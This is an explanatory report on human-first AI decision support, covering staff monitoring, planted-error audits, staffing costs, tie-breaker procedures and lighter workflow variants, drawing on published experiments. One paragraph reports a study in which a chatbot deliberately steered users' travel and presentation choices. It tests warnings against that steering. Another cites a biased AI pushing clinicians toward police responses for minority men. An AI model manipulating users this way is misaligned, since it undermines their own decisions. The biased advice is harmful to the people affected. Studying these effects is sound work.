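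Nearly all of the veterinary radiologists' 70 revisions moved towards the AI, with 47 adding a finding that it had flagged and 18 withdrawing one that it had not. Revision rates are also ambiguous because few revisions can mean either that people ignored the output or that they considered it and disagreed. One radiologist complained of spending "time searching for something" that turned out not to be there, which a revision count would not show.

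The measures are more useful together than alone. The patterns below are what one would expect from each failure, but they do not come from a validated test.

| What people are doing | Time to first entry | First answers | After the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering anything | Very short, similar for every case | Little better than guessing | Frequent changes to the AI's answer |
| Leaving defaults | Very short | Right on normal cases, wrong on abnormal ones | Changes wherever the AI flags something |
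| Looking at the output early | Normal or short | Close to the AI's, including its mistakes | Hardly any changes, because the answers already agree |
| Examining less thoroughly | Somewhat shorter than unaided | Somewhat worse than unaided | More changes than a full examination would need |
| Ignoring the AI | Normal | As good as unaided | Hardly any changes, despite disagreements |

### Planting cases with wrong output

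Seeing the AI's answer early is the hardest failure to catch, because it can make first answers look better. The best cases for detecting it are those the AI gets wrong. If people's first answers repeat the AI's mistakes more often than their unaided answers do, some people have probably looked early.

Everyday work may contain too few AI errors for this comparison, so a service can plant some. Alberdi and colleagues proposed mixing fictitious cases with incorrect CAD output into readers' normal workload, rarely, but often enough to remind them how the software can fail. The same cases can serve as an audit. Suppose that unaided staff make the AI's mistake on 30% of planted cases and that first answers in the human-first workflow match it on 44%. If some people copy the AI and the rest judge as they would alone, the share who copy is

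(44 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30) = 20%

These numbers are invented. A real service would also have to rule out that staff had simply learned to predict the AI.

A planted error is a good test of effort only if most attentive people would catch it. Beck's workers caught 82% of wrong values with a simple misprint, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Missing the second kind is weak evidence of low effort. Alberdi's six undetectable cancers would have been just as misleading as a test of effort. A service should therefore try out its planted cases on attentive colleagues working without AI, and keep only those that most of them get right. It must also keep the cases out of real patients' records and stop anyone from acting on them.

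### Estimating the share of careless answers

First-answer accuracy can also give a rough estimate of how many entries are perfunctory. Assume that each initial judgment is either a full examination, as accurate as unaided work, or a careless entry. If q is the share of careless entries, then

First-answer accuracy = (1 − q) × unaided accuracy + q × accuracy of a careless answer

Rearranging this gives

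q = (unaided accuracy − first-answer accuracy) ÷ (unaided accuracy − accuracy of a careless answer)

Suppose staff are right 80% of the time unaided, their first answers in the human-first workflow are right 74% of the time, and a careless answer would be right 50% of the time. The share of careless first answers is then q = (80 − 74) ÷ (80 − 50) = 20%. On these invented figures, one first answer in five involves no independent judgment, but the service counts every first answer as compliant.

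The six-point gap could have other causes. The human-first cases may have been harder, or staff may have been more tired or interrupted more often. People may also have tried unusually hard during the baseline because they knew it was a test. Randomly choosing which cases staff decide alone, and spreading them over ordinary shifts, deals with most of these problems.

The formula does not account for people examining every case a little less well. If nobody entered a careless answer but everyone's accuracy slipped to 74%, it would still give a careless share of 20%. Entry times can help distinguish the two situations. If the fastest fifth of entries are right 50% of the time and the rest 80%, that suggests a mix of careless and proper entries. If fast and slow entries are both right 74% of the time, a general drop in effort is more likely. Easy cases complicate this comparison because people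 get them right quickly, which can raise the accuracy of fast entries even when some are careless.

Seeing the AI's answer early distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If a fifth of first answers were copied from an AI that is 90% accurate, and the rest were real judgments, first-answer accuracy would be 82% and q would be about −7%. A negative q is therefore a reason to check whether people can see the AI's answer too soon. Even when q is small and positive, there can be both careless and copied entries whose effects partly cancel out.

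The accuracy of a careless answer depends on the task. Someone choosing at random among the five medicines in a Swaroop puzzle would pick the best one 20% of the time. If a quick glance is enough to reach 60% accuracy in the example above, q rises from 20% to 30%.

Where abnormalities are rare, plain accuracy makes the formula useless. A veterinary radiologist who left every answer at "no" would have been right on 93% of findings while missing every abnormality. The human-first group, who did look, ended up 90% accurate, so plain accuracy makes them appear worse than someone who never looked. Measuring accuracy separately on abnormal and normal cases and averaging the two fixes this. Someone who always answers "no" then scores 0% on abnormal cases and 100% on normal ones, for an average of 50%, the same as random guessing. By this measure the human-first radiologists scored 87%.

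The estimate is also subject to chance. With 400 cases in the baseline and 400 in the human-first workflow, the 20% in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points either way, giving a range of 2% to 38%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 5,000 cases in each group. A large department might collect that many cases with known answers, but one person rarely could, so a service should not use q to judge individuals.

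### When staff know about the clock

Telling staff that the software times their first answers will change those times. Some people will examine cases more carefully, as intended. Others will open a case, do something else and enter an answer once a plausible amount of time has passed. A minimum time encourages this because people then know how long to wait. Such waiting adds to the service's logged reading time without improving judgments.

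Researchers can sometimes limit the problem by not telling participants why they are being measured. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists knew that a device would follow their gaze over chest X-rays, but not what the researchers wanted to learn from it. An employer that monitors its staff permanently can't keep the purpose vague for long without losing their trust, and people who feel spied on have more reason to game the measure.

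A service can tell staff that it logs times, first answers and revisions, and that some cases have planted errors, and still get useful data as long as it doesn't say which cases. Accuracy should count for more than time, because a long examination is easier to fake than a correct answer on a case where the AI is wrong. If first answers become slower but no more accurate when monitoring begins, people are probably taking longer only to appear careful. If the answers also become more accurate, some of the earlier entries were probably careless. Repeating the comparison some months later would show whether the improvement lasted.

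How the service uses the results also affects how reliable they are. People who fear a reprimand will protect their figures, for instance by looking at the AI's output early. Nishikawa recommended using the results to teach instead. He told Radiology Today that annual reviews would almost certainly turn up cases in which radiologists had ignored a correct mark from the software, and that seeing these would teach them what it could find. A human-first service can also show staff the cases in which their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, so that they can see what their own judgment contributed.

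Better software design can reduce the need for monitoring. Alberdi and colleagues suggest changing CAD tools so that departures from the protocol become impractical or harder to justify. Radiology Today describes one such design, from Radboud University in Nijmegen, in which the software comments on a part of the image only after the radiologist clicks on it. Radiologists can't use it to decide where to look, so they lose the main reason to consult it early. They could still click all over the image without much thought, but this would be visible in the log of clicks.

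## Working out staffing and the cost of each error avoided

If a service has timed its staff both judging first and seeing the AI's answer first, it can convert the difference into staff hours and then into a cost per error avoided. The calculation is short, but the result depends on how busy the staff already are, how the service settles disagreements and how often the AI is right.

### From seconds to staff

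The number of cases a person can handle in an hour is 3,600 divided by the seconds each case takes. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure took 39 seconds per puzzle with concurrent display and 56 seconds in the human-first order. At those speeds, one person handles about 92 cases an hour with concurrent display and 64 in the human-first order, or 30% fewer.

Staffing has to rise by a larger percentage than throughput falls. Handling the same number of cases takes 56 ÷ 39 = 1.44 times as many hours, so hiring 30% more people won't make up for a 30% fall in throughput. At 1,000 cases a day, the extra 17 seconds per case add 4.7 hours of work.

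On longer tasks, throughput can fall by more or less than this. It falls by 37% using the times from Hsu's lung-scan study (124 and 197 seconds), and by 8% using those for the American doctors in Everett's trial (631 and 688 seconds). The loss is also smaller if people have other work to do on each case. An extra minute of paperwork per case in either order raises the puzzle times to 99 and 116 seconds, and throughput then falls by 15% instead of 30%.

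Some services don't have the reading times needed for this calculation. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) describes a radiology service whose image archive recorded when a radiologist closed an examination but not when they opened it. The researchers estimated reading times from the gaps between closures, as Schwartz's team did for mammograms. They used only gaps from before the AI was introduced, and assumed that it would not change how long people spent on a case. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for software that only reorders the queue, but it doesn't work for a human-first rule, because a manager needs to know how much the rule changes reading time.

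### Why waits grow faster than reading times

A few extra seconds per case can cause long delays when staff have little time to spare. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, show how to calculate this for radiology. Their simplest model has one radiologist, who reads cases in the order they arrive. Both the arrivals and the reading times vary at random around an average. The share of time the radiologist is busy, called the traffic intensity and written ρ, is

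ρ = cases arriving per second × average reading time in seconds

The average number of cases waiting or being read is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). Dividing this by the arrival rate gives the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, a rule known as Little's law. Subtracting the reading time leaves the wait:

Average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average reading time

Suppose 60 cases arrive each hour. At 39 seconds per case, the person is busy 65% of the time and a case waits 72 seconds on average. At 56 seconds, the person is busy 93% of the time and the average wait is 13 minutes. A 44% increase in reading time therefore makes the wait almost eleven times as long. Another two seconds per case would raise the average wait to 28 minutes. If 65 cases arrived each hour, one person taking 56 seconds per case could not keep up, and the queue would keep growing.

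The reason is that people clear a backlog in the time left over from new cases. Sixty cases an hour leave 21 minutes free at 39 seconds each but only four at 56 seconds, so the queue takes much longer to clear after a burst of arrivals. At 30 cases an hour, the extra 17 seconds per case would lengthen the average wait from 19 seconds to 49, which few services would notice.

Real waits will differ from these figures. They are shorter when several people share one queue or when reading times vary less. If every case took the same time, the average wait would halve. Waits are longer when cases arrive in batches. The formula gives a long-run average, so if a shift starts with an empty queue, waits are shorter at first and gradually rise towards that average.

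A service could let the AI move urgent cases to the front of the queue. In the model by Thompson and colleagues, the radiologist stops other work as soon as a flagged case arrives. If the AI flagged a tenth of the 60 cases, those would wait about six seconds on average, and the rest between 14 and 15 minutes. But moving a case to the front reveals that the AI flagged it, and people would often have to abandon an initial judgment halfway through. Services that need both urgent handling and independent first answers would have to sort the queue another way.

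### Paying for disagreements

The time per case also has to include settling disagreements. If each disagreement takes ten minutes to settle (an invented figure) and 37% of cases have one, as in Browning's human-first phase, this adds 3.7 minutes to the average case.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined what they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they differ, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's output, and that answer is final.

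The results come from a reanalysis of ten existing datasets, so nobody worked this way in practice. The datasets contain over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, identifying deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI, and worked out what the final decision would have been. They then compared these decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

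Across the ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in every dataset, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points, though the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI explained its answers. Its three clear or probable losses were all on the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on those reviews, so a second person's answer was little better than a random guess.

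The average hides a large loss on the cases that a human-first rule is supposed to protect. The AI was right 77% of the time. On those cases, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice, but where the AI was wrong it was 11.9 points less accurate. Both differences come from how the two arrangements settled disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Right decision with AI advice | Right decision with a tie-breaker |
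|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, and they sided with a correct AI twice as often. They also tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, which is why they did so badly in the bottom row.

This matters for planning because a simple calculation assumes that errors are independent. If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, then under that assumption

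Accuracy = h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. If h and a are both 80%, the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. But it assumes tie-breakers are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, whereas in the data they were right 71% of the time in one situation and 47% in the other. A service should therefore test the procedure on its own past cases instead of relying on the formula.

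In at least three of the ten datasets, people were already using a human-first workflow: they answered before seeing the AI's advice and then revised. The tie-breaker procedure beat them by 5.8 points on predicting rearrest, 4.6 on deepfakes and 4.7 on one set of skin lesions, though the skin result could be due to chance. They apparently lost accuracy by keeping first answers that the AI had correctly contradicted. Handing those cases to a colleague might recover some of that accuracy.

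Some of that gain could disappear in practice. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might change how they judged the case. Careless first answers would also do more damage, because one that happened to match a wrong answer from the AI would close the case without anyone having looked at it properly.

### Expensive compared with what?

In the reanalysis, a second person had to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That comes to about 1.2 to 1.5 human judgments per case, compared with one for AI advice and at least two for the double reading used in English breast screening. A human-first workflow also uses one person per case, but that person spends longer on it. Counting judgments leaves out this extra time, so it is better to compare the workflows by staff time.

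The figures below combine the tie-breaking rates that Berger and colleagues found with the times people took without AI in two other studies. They are illustrations, because nobody has measured tie-breaking rates for these tasks. The lung readers were looking for several nodules on each scan, which gives people more to disagree about than a yes-or-no question.

| Arrangement | Timed puzzles, seconds per case | Hsu's lung scans, seconds per case |
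|---|---|---|
| Concurrent display | 39 | 124 |
| Human-first | 56 | 197 |
| Independent judgments with a tie-breaker | 49–61 | 187–232 |
| Two people without AI | 82 | 312 |

Human-first work can add or save time, depending on what it replaces. In a service that already uses concurrent display, it would increase the time spent reading lung scans by 59%. In a service where two people read every scan, replacing one of them with an AI and having the other answer first would reduce reading time by 37%. That service would also have to check that it wasn't missing cancers that the second reader used to catch.

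On these figures, the tie-breaker procedure takes about as long as human-first work. For the puzzles, the two would take equally long if people and the AI disagreed on 37% of cases. However, disputed cases are probably harder than average, so tie-breakers may need longer than the time assumed in the table.

Tie-breakers may also be more expensive. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping experienced staff for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, the weakest third did 17 points better with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but one point worse with a weak one. If a senior colleague costs twice as much per minute and breaks the tie on a third of cases, the average case takes 1.33 judgments but costs as much as 1.67 ordinary ones. That is still less than the cost of double reading, which takes two.

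A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the procedure with a majority vote of three people. Across six datasets, the procedure used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. Organisations that already pay for panels therefore have the most to save.

### When answering first reduces errors

A human-first rule helps on some cases and hurts on others. Suppose it reduces overreliance, raising the accuracy of final decisions by g percentage points where the AI is wrong, but increases underreliance, lowering accuracy by l points where the AI is right. If the AI is right on a share a of cases, then compared with concurrent display

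Net gain in accuracy = (1 − a) × g − a × l

The gain is positive only while

a < g ÷ (g + l)

For example, if g is 10 points and l is 2, the break-even is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, so the rule reduces errors only if the AI is right less than 83% of the time. The gain when the AI is wrong is five times the loss when it is right, but a more accurate AI is right so often that the losses add up to more than the gains.

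If the AI is 80% accurate, the net gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points, or one error avoided in every 250 cases. At 17 extra seconds per case, avoiding one error takes about 71 minutes of staff time (250 × 17 seconds). The table shows how quickly this figure changes with the AI's accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Errors avoided per 1,000 cases | Staff time per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
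| 70% | 16 | 18 minutes |
| 75% | 10 | 28 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 71 minutes |
| 82% | 1.6 | 177 minutes |
| 85% | −2 | the rule adds errors |
| 90% | −8 | the rule adds errors |

If a fifth of first answers are perfunctory, and those cases turn out as they would have with concurrent display, the net gain at 80% accuracy falls to 0.32 percentage points. The extra time per error avoided rises from 71 to about 89 minutes if the average case still takes 17 seconds longer. If perfunctory answers took no extra time, the figure would stay at 71 minutes, but the service would still avoid fewer errors.

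The cost of each error avoided would also rise if the AI improved. A service that adopts the rule with an AI that is right 75% of the time, and later installs a version that is right 85% of the time, could be paying for a rule that adds errors without noticing. It should recalculate the cost whenever it updates the software, using the AI's accuracy on its own cases rather than the supplier's figure.

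An ordinary service could not confirm a gain of 0.4 percentage points by counting errors. If about one in ten final decisions were wrong, a trial would need roughly 88,000 cases in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Measuring g and l separately is more practical, because a service can collect or plant enough cases where the AI is wrong.

### Measured gains and losses

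Existing experiments give very different values for g and l. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, g was 19 points and l about 5 across the three forcing designs, so the break-even accuracy is about 79%. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so the formula predicts a net gain of about one point, which matches the overall result.

In the veterinary experiment, by contrast, g was 4 points and l was 2 on the findings where experts disagreed least. The break-even was therefore 67%, far below the AI's overall accuracy of 94%. At 94% accuracy, the rule would add about 16 errors per 1,000 findings, if those small differences are real.

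*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows why a service should take g from final decisions, not first answers. The study asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A simulated AI gave the right rating in two cases and the opposite rating in the last. One group judged each case, then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it. The other group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgment with the AI's rating off the screen.

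On the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. On the two cases where the AI was right, 35.1% of people who had not seen its rating got both correct, compared with 63.2% of those who had. On these answers alone, people who had not seen the rating did 29 percentage points better when the AI was wrong and 28 points worse when it was right. The two differences aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers a single case and the second requires two correct answers.

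Most of the gain disappeared once the human-first group saw the AI's wrong rating. Only 43.2% of them were still right after confirming or changing their first answer, against 34.2% of the people who saw the AI's rating from the start. This 9-point gap is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 25. A service that calculated g from first answers would have estimated it at 29 points.

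Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's mistaken rating, while 32 chose "medium". Whether a "medium" rating counts as a full error depends on what happens next, because one that leads to a closer look at the case does less harm than one that settles it.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers nine cases, three with wrong AI ratings, and made the evidence clearer. People who judged first again started closer to the evidence, by 9 or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But after seeing the wrong ratings, nearly the same share of each group got all three cases right, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others.

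When the AI was right, Agudo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in either innocent or guilty cases, tested separately. They conclude that correct AI support helps less than one might expect. But the test combining both kinds of case was significant (p = 0.022), and people who had already seen the AI's correct rating were 2 to 3.5 points closer to the evidence, so there was probably a small benefit. Agudo and colleagues don't report how accurate the human-first group's final decisions were when the AI was right in either experiment, so we can't get a value of l for the formula from their results.

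There is also evidence that the loss can disappear. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment published in 2025, physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it with the clinical information. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. If l is zero, the break-even is 100% and the rule reduces errors however good the AI is. But the American doctors in Everett's trial did slightly worse when they answered first, so the evidence on physicians is mixed.

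The puzzle experiments let us estimate the time needed to avoid each error directly, without g and l. Under time pressure in the first experiment, answering first took 17 extra seconds, and the average accuracy score was 0.03 higher. That is about nine minutes of work for each extra point, meaning one more best answer. Given the standard errors, the true figure could be as low as three minutes, or answering first could have reduced accuracy as well as taking longer. The estimate is much lower than in the 80% illustration partly because the AI recommended the best medicine only 60% of the time.

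### Unequal harms and benefits outside the sum

The break-even formula counts every error equally. If a mistake that the rule prevents does w times as much harm as a mistake that it causes, the condition becomes

a < w × g ÷ (w × g + l)

With g at 10 and l at 2, the break-even rises from 83% to 96% if the prevented mistakes are five times as harmful, and falls to 50% if they are a fifth as harmful. The choice of how to weight harm can matter more than any of the timings.

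A pathologist can miss a cancer by relying on the AI too much or too little. A service should therefore work out separately how the rule changes missed cases and false alarms, and weight those rather than overreliance and underreliance. Berger and colleagues note in their companion paper that developers can adjust an AI to favour one kind of error, which people find hard to do consistently. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a service could investigate every case that either the person or the AI considers abnormal, and accept the extra work.

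The value of staff time also varies. At an invented cost of £60 an hour, 71 minutes come to £71, which is cheap for avoiding a missed cancer but expensive for avoiding a misfiled form. Wages are a poor guide to the value of staff time when staff are near capacity, because cases also wait longer. In the queueing example, each case waited nearly 12 minutes longer in the human-first order. Over the 250 cases it takes to avoid one error, that adds up to about 50 hours of waiting. If the cases are patients with possible strokes, the delay may do more harm than the error.

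The calculation leaves out other benefits that build up slowly. People who always see the AI's answer from the start may become worse at judging cases alone. Berger and colleagues cite concerns about this among medical staff, and early education studies in which students relied on AI and learned less. They also cite more favourable results when students tried a problem before seeing the AI's solution. Evidence from students is only a rough guide to experienced professionals, but the possible effect on the calculation is large. If people using concurrent display gradually caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, so that g rose from 10 points to 15, the time needed to avoid one error at 80% accuracy would fall from 71 minutes to 20.

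Records of first answers also show where staff and the AI disagree, which can reveal that an update has made the AI worse or that it does badly on patients from a particular clinic. A service doesn't need a first answer on every case for this, so it shouldn't count the full value of the records as a reason to apply the rule to all cases.

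## Making the first judgment cheaper

A service that can't sustain a full human-first rule can use a lighter version. It can ask for a shorter first answer, require one in fewer cases, show less of the AI's output afterwards, or show the output only when someone asks for it. These changes save time at different steps, but each gives up some protection. People may also follow a lighter rule for longer. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, thinks that professionals in medicine or law may put up with a demanding interface, but that people making routine decisions usually abandon one.

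### How much to record

The shortest first answer is a single click, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The longest is a complete report, like the one Browning's pathologists had to lock before they saw the AI's output. If staff have to write that report anyway and can reuse it as the final one, locking it early adds almost no work. A separate form that duplicates the report takes extra time. If the form takes a minute and a click takes two seconds (invented figures), replacing the form with a click saves about 16 hours of staff time per 1,000 cases, though it doesn't reduce the time people spend examining each case.

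A yes-or-no answer hides some disagreements. A pathologist may call a slide cancerous because of a harmless area while the AI marks a real tumour elsewhere, and the software will record that they agree. A yes-or-no answer also hides small changes of mind. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Howard's team in which people judged pairs of faces on a seven-point scale of certainty. The AI's judgment shifted their certainty towards it. If a service recorded only "yes" or "no", such a shift would show up only when it changed the answer. A confidence rating takes one more click and makes the shift visible.

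Longer first answers don't clearly protect people better from the AI's errors. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people write customer-support answers with the help of a language model and a reference document. Some of the model's drafts contained invented statements. The three cognitive forcing functions the researchers tested improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented statements. People who already had a correct answer often added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted, so a correct first answer could still end up in a wrong final one.

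A second experiment tested a written response directly, though people wrote it after a warning rather than before seeing the AI's output. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without warnings, people followed its steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When the warnings also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two rates. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to make people write more than the service will use.

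### Which cases need a first answer

A service can require first answers on a random sample of cases. If people work the same way on every case, requiring them on a fifth of cases, for example, adds a fifth as much time and avoids a fifth as many errors as requiring them on all cases, so the added time per avoided error stays the same.

Random sampling is more efficient for monitoring the AI. If staff and the AI disagree on about 30% of cases, staff's first answers on 1,000 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points.

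To get more protection per minute, the service has to choose cases for first judgment where the AI is more often wrong or where a mistake would do more harm. A judge-first rule that adds errors across the whole caseload can still reduce them on the cases where the AI is least reliable, according to the break-even formula. The AI's confidence score is one way to find those cases, but it will miss the ones where the AI is confidently wrong, and those may be the most dangerous.

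If staff know that cases are chosen by the AI's confidence, they can infer that it is unsure when they are asked for a first answer and confident when they are not. They may then check the remaining cases less carefully. Adding some randomly chosen cases makes these inferences less reliable, but it also takes up time on cases where a first answer is less useful.

A service could also decide whom to ask for a first answer. Swaroop and colleagues gave people easy and hard puzzles that looked alike. In an exploratory analysis of the timed sessions, they divided participants into those who overrelied on the AI more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles, people who overrelied more scored 55% when they saw the AI's answer alongside the puzzle and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way but took longer when they answered first. People who overrelied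 less gained little accuracy from answering first and were usually slower. These results suggest requiring first answers on hard cases from people who tend to overrely. However, the researchers classified people by their behaviour in the same experiment, so the gain might be smaller if a service had to predict who would overrely.

Staff may also resent a rule that applies to some of them and not others, especially if they can work out why. Varying the rule by type of case is easier to defend. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying the AI's advice in high-risk work, such as passport control or healthcare, and showing it from the start in low-risk work where speed matters more.

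### What to show after the first answer

When a person's first answer matches the AI's, there is often nothing to review, so a service could show the AI's output only when the two differ. The software would have to compare the two answers, which is another reason to record the first answer as a choice rather than free text.

Hiding the AI's output when it agrees with the person saves less review time than the share of hidden outputs suggests. Suppose people disagree with the AI on 40% of cases, and need 30 seconds to review a disagreement but only 5 to see that the AI agrees. Reviewing every output takes 15 seconds per case on average. Hiding the 60% that agree saves only 3 of those seconds, because reviewing disagreements takes the other 12.

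Kokje and colleagues tested this arrangement with 86 people recruited online in Germany. For each of 120 pairs of photographs, participants decided whether both showed the same man. They judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with concurrent display and 40 in a human-first workflow that showed the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Participants knew this rule, so they could tell that the AI agreed when no answer appeared. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. The best-performing tenth of participants earned a bonus.

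People changed their answer in 44% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. Overall accuracy was 93.2% in this workflow, and the published error rates imply about 92.3% with concurrent display. The difference was not statistically significant, but both were significantly more accurate than working without AI.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Their figures support this only for the advice that people saw. In the human-first workflow, people rejected 41% of the correct advice they saw, compared with about 6% under concurrent display. But the human-first workflow showed them only advice that they had already disagreed with, so a high rejection rate is unsurprising. When every pair is counted, including those where people saw no advice, underreliance is lower in the human-first workflow.

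| Wrong final decisions per 1,000 pairs | Concurrent display | Human-first, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Gave the same wrong answer as the AI without seeing it | not applicable | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

In the human-first workflow, people made fewer mistakes when the AI was right and significantly more when it was wrong. They had made most of the mistakes they shared with the AI on their own, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Showing the AI's answer on those pairs wouldn't have helped, because it would have confirmed the mistake. Hiding the AI's answer when it agrees with the person's therefore loses little on a yes-or-no question, compared with a human-first workflow that always shows it. It loses more when the output includes a location, a probability or a list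 of findings, since people can agree with the AI's overall answer and still learn from the details.

The disagreement message also did some harm when the AI was wrong. In those cases, 74% of first answers were right but only 62% of final ones, compared with 72% under concurrent display. Perhaps being contradicted made people doubt a correct answer more than seeing the AI's answer from the start would have. The AI was wrong only about three times per person in each arrangement, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

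The main text of the study gives no response times, but it implies that the AI's answer appeared on only about 15% of the human-first pairs, which would make the second step short on average. But people had to examine every pair unaided first, so this may still have taken longer than showing the AI's answer alongside each pair.

After each disagreement, people also rated their confidence in their final answer. They were more confident when they had rightly rejected the AI's advice than when they had made a mistake. When they had rightly accepted its advice, they were no more confident than when they were wrong. A service could send low-confidence answers from these disagreements to a colleague, but many of those answers would already be correct.

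### Showing only part of the answer

A service can also show only what the AI has detected and hold back its conclusion. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, published in 2022, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

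A flag may take less time to read than a recommendation with reasons. But if people can easily disregard a flag when the AI is biased, they may also disregard it when the AI has found something important. A service should test both cases before it replaces recommendations with flags.

Another option is to show part of the AI's reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (Poonsiriwong et al., 2025) had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 correct spelling and grammar. They received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it further. Shortening an explanation may save reading time, but on this evidence it also gives less protection against overreliance.

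### Letting people ask for the output

Showing the AI's answer only on request saves people the time of reviewing it whenever they don't ask. In another of the face-matching experiments, 80 people each judged 160 pairs, half with concurrent display and half with a key that revealed the AI's answer. They pressed the key on 27% of the pairs where it was available.

Accuracy was about the same overall. When the AI was right, people did slightly better with concurrent display, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better with advice on request, but it gave too few wrong answers to be sure.

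People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it. This made them more accurate than with concurrent display when the advice was correct, but didn't protect them when it was wrong. When they hadn't asked, they made fewer mistakes on the pairs the AI got wrong and more on the pairs it got right. People presumably asked when they were unsure, so these differences partly reflect which pairs they asked about and don't isolate the effect of asking.

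Showing the AI's answer only on request doesn't guarantee that people judge the case first. In the experiment, people could reveal the AI's answer and then give a single decision, so there was no record of what they thought beforehand. Someone who presses the key as soon as each case opens is effectively using concurrent display. To get initial judgments, a service has to require them before people can reveal the AI's answer.

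It also depends on people knowing when they need help, and someone who is confident and wrong won't ask. Willingness to ask also varies. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people who don't enjoy hard thinking rarely requested optional AI help, while people who do enjoy it requested help more than twice as readily.

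Hiding only the supporting detail behind the key burdens people less. In the remaining face-matching experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could sometimes choose to see a similarity score too. They asked for the score on 13% of pairs, more often when the AI was wrong (20%) than when it was right (12%). They then agreed with the AI less, which suggests they asked because they already doubted it, but they also rejected correct answers more often. The scores brought no overall benefit even when everyone saw them, so hiding them by default would have lost little. However, a similarity score doesn't explain the AI's answer. In an experiment by Papenkordt with text explanations, cited by Kokje and colleagues, people who asked for the explanations relied on the AI more.

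### Software that chooses the kind of help

Buçinca and colleagues let software choose what help people received on each question. Participants read about a fictional person's health, goals and preferences and picked the better of two sets of exercises. The software could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation only on request. None of these options required participants to answer first, so the study did not test the human-first rule itself.

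To learn which kind of help worked best, the researchers first collected data from 142 people who received the different kinds largely at random. They sorted each question by its subject, whether the AI was right, how much the person seemed to know and how much the person enjoyed thinking. This gave 64 possible situations. The software then learned which kind of help earned the highest reward in each, where

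Reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × later accuracy without AI

The software optimizes only for the current answer when λ is 0, and only for what people learn when λ is 1. The reward did not include time, but a service could subtract a penalty for each second the help takes.

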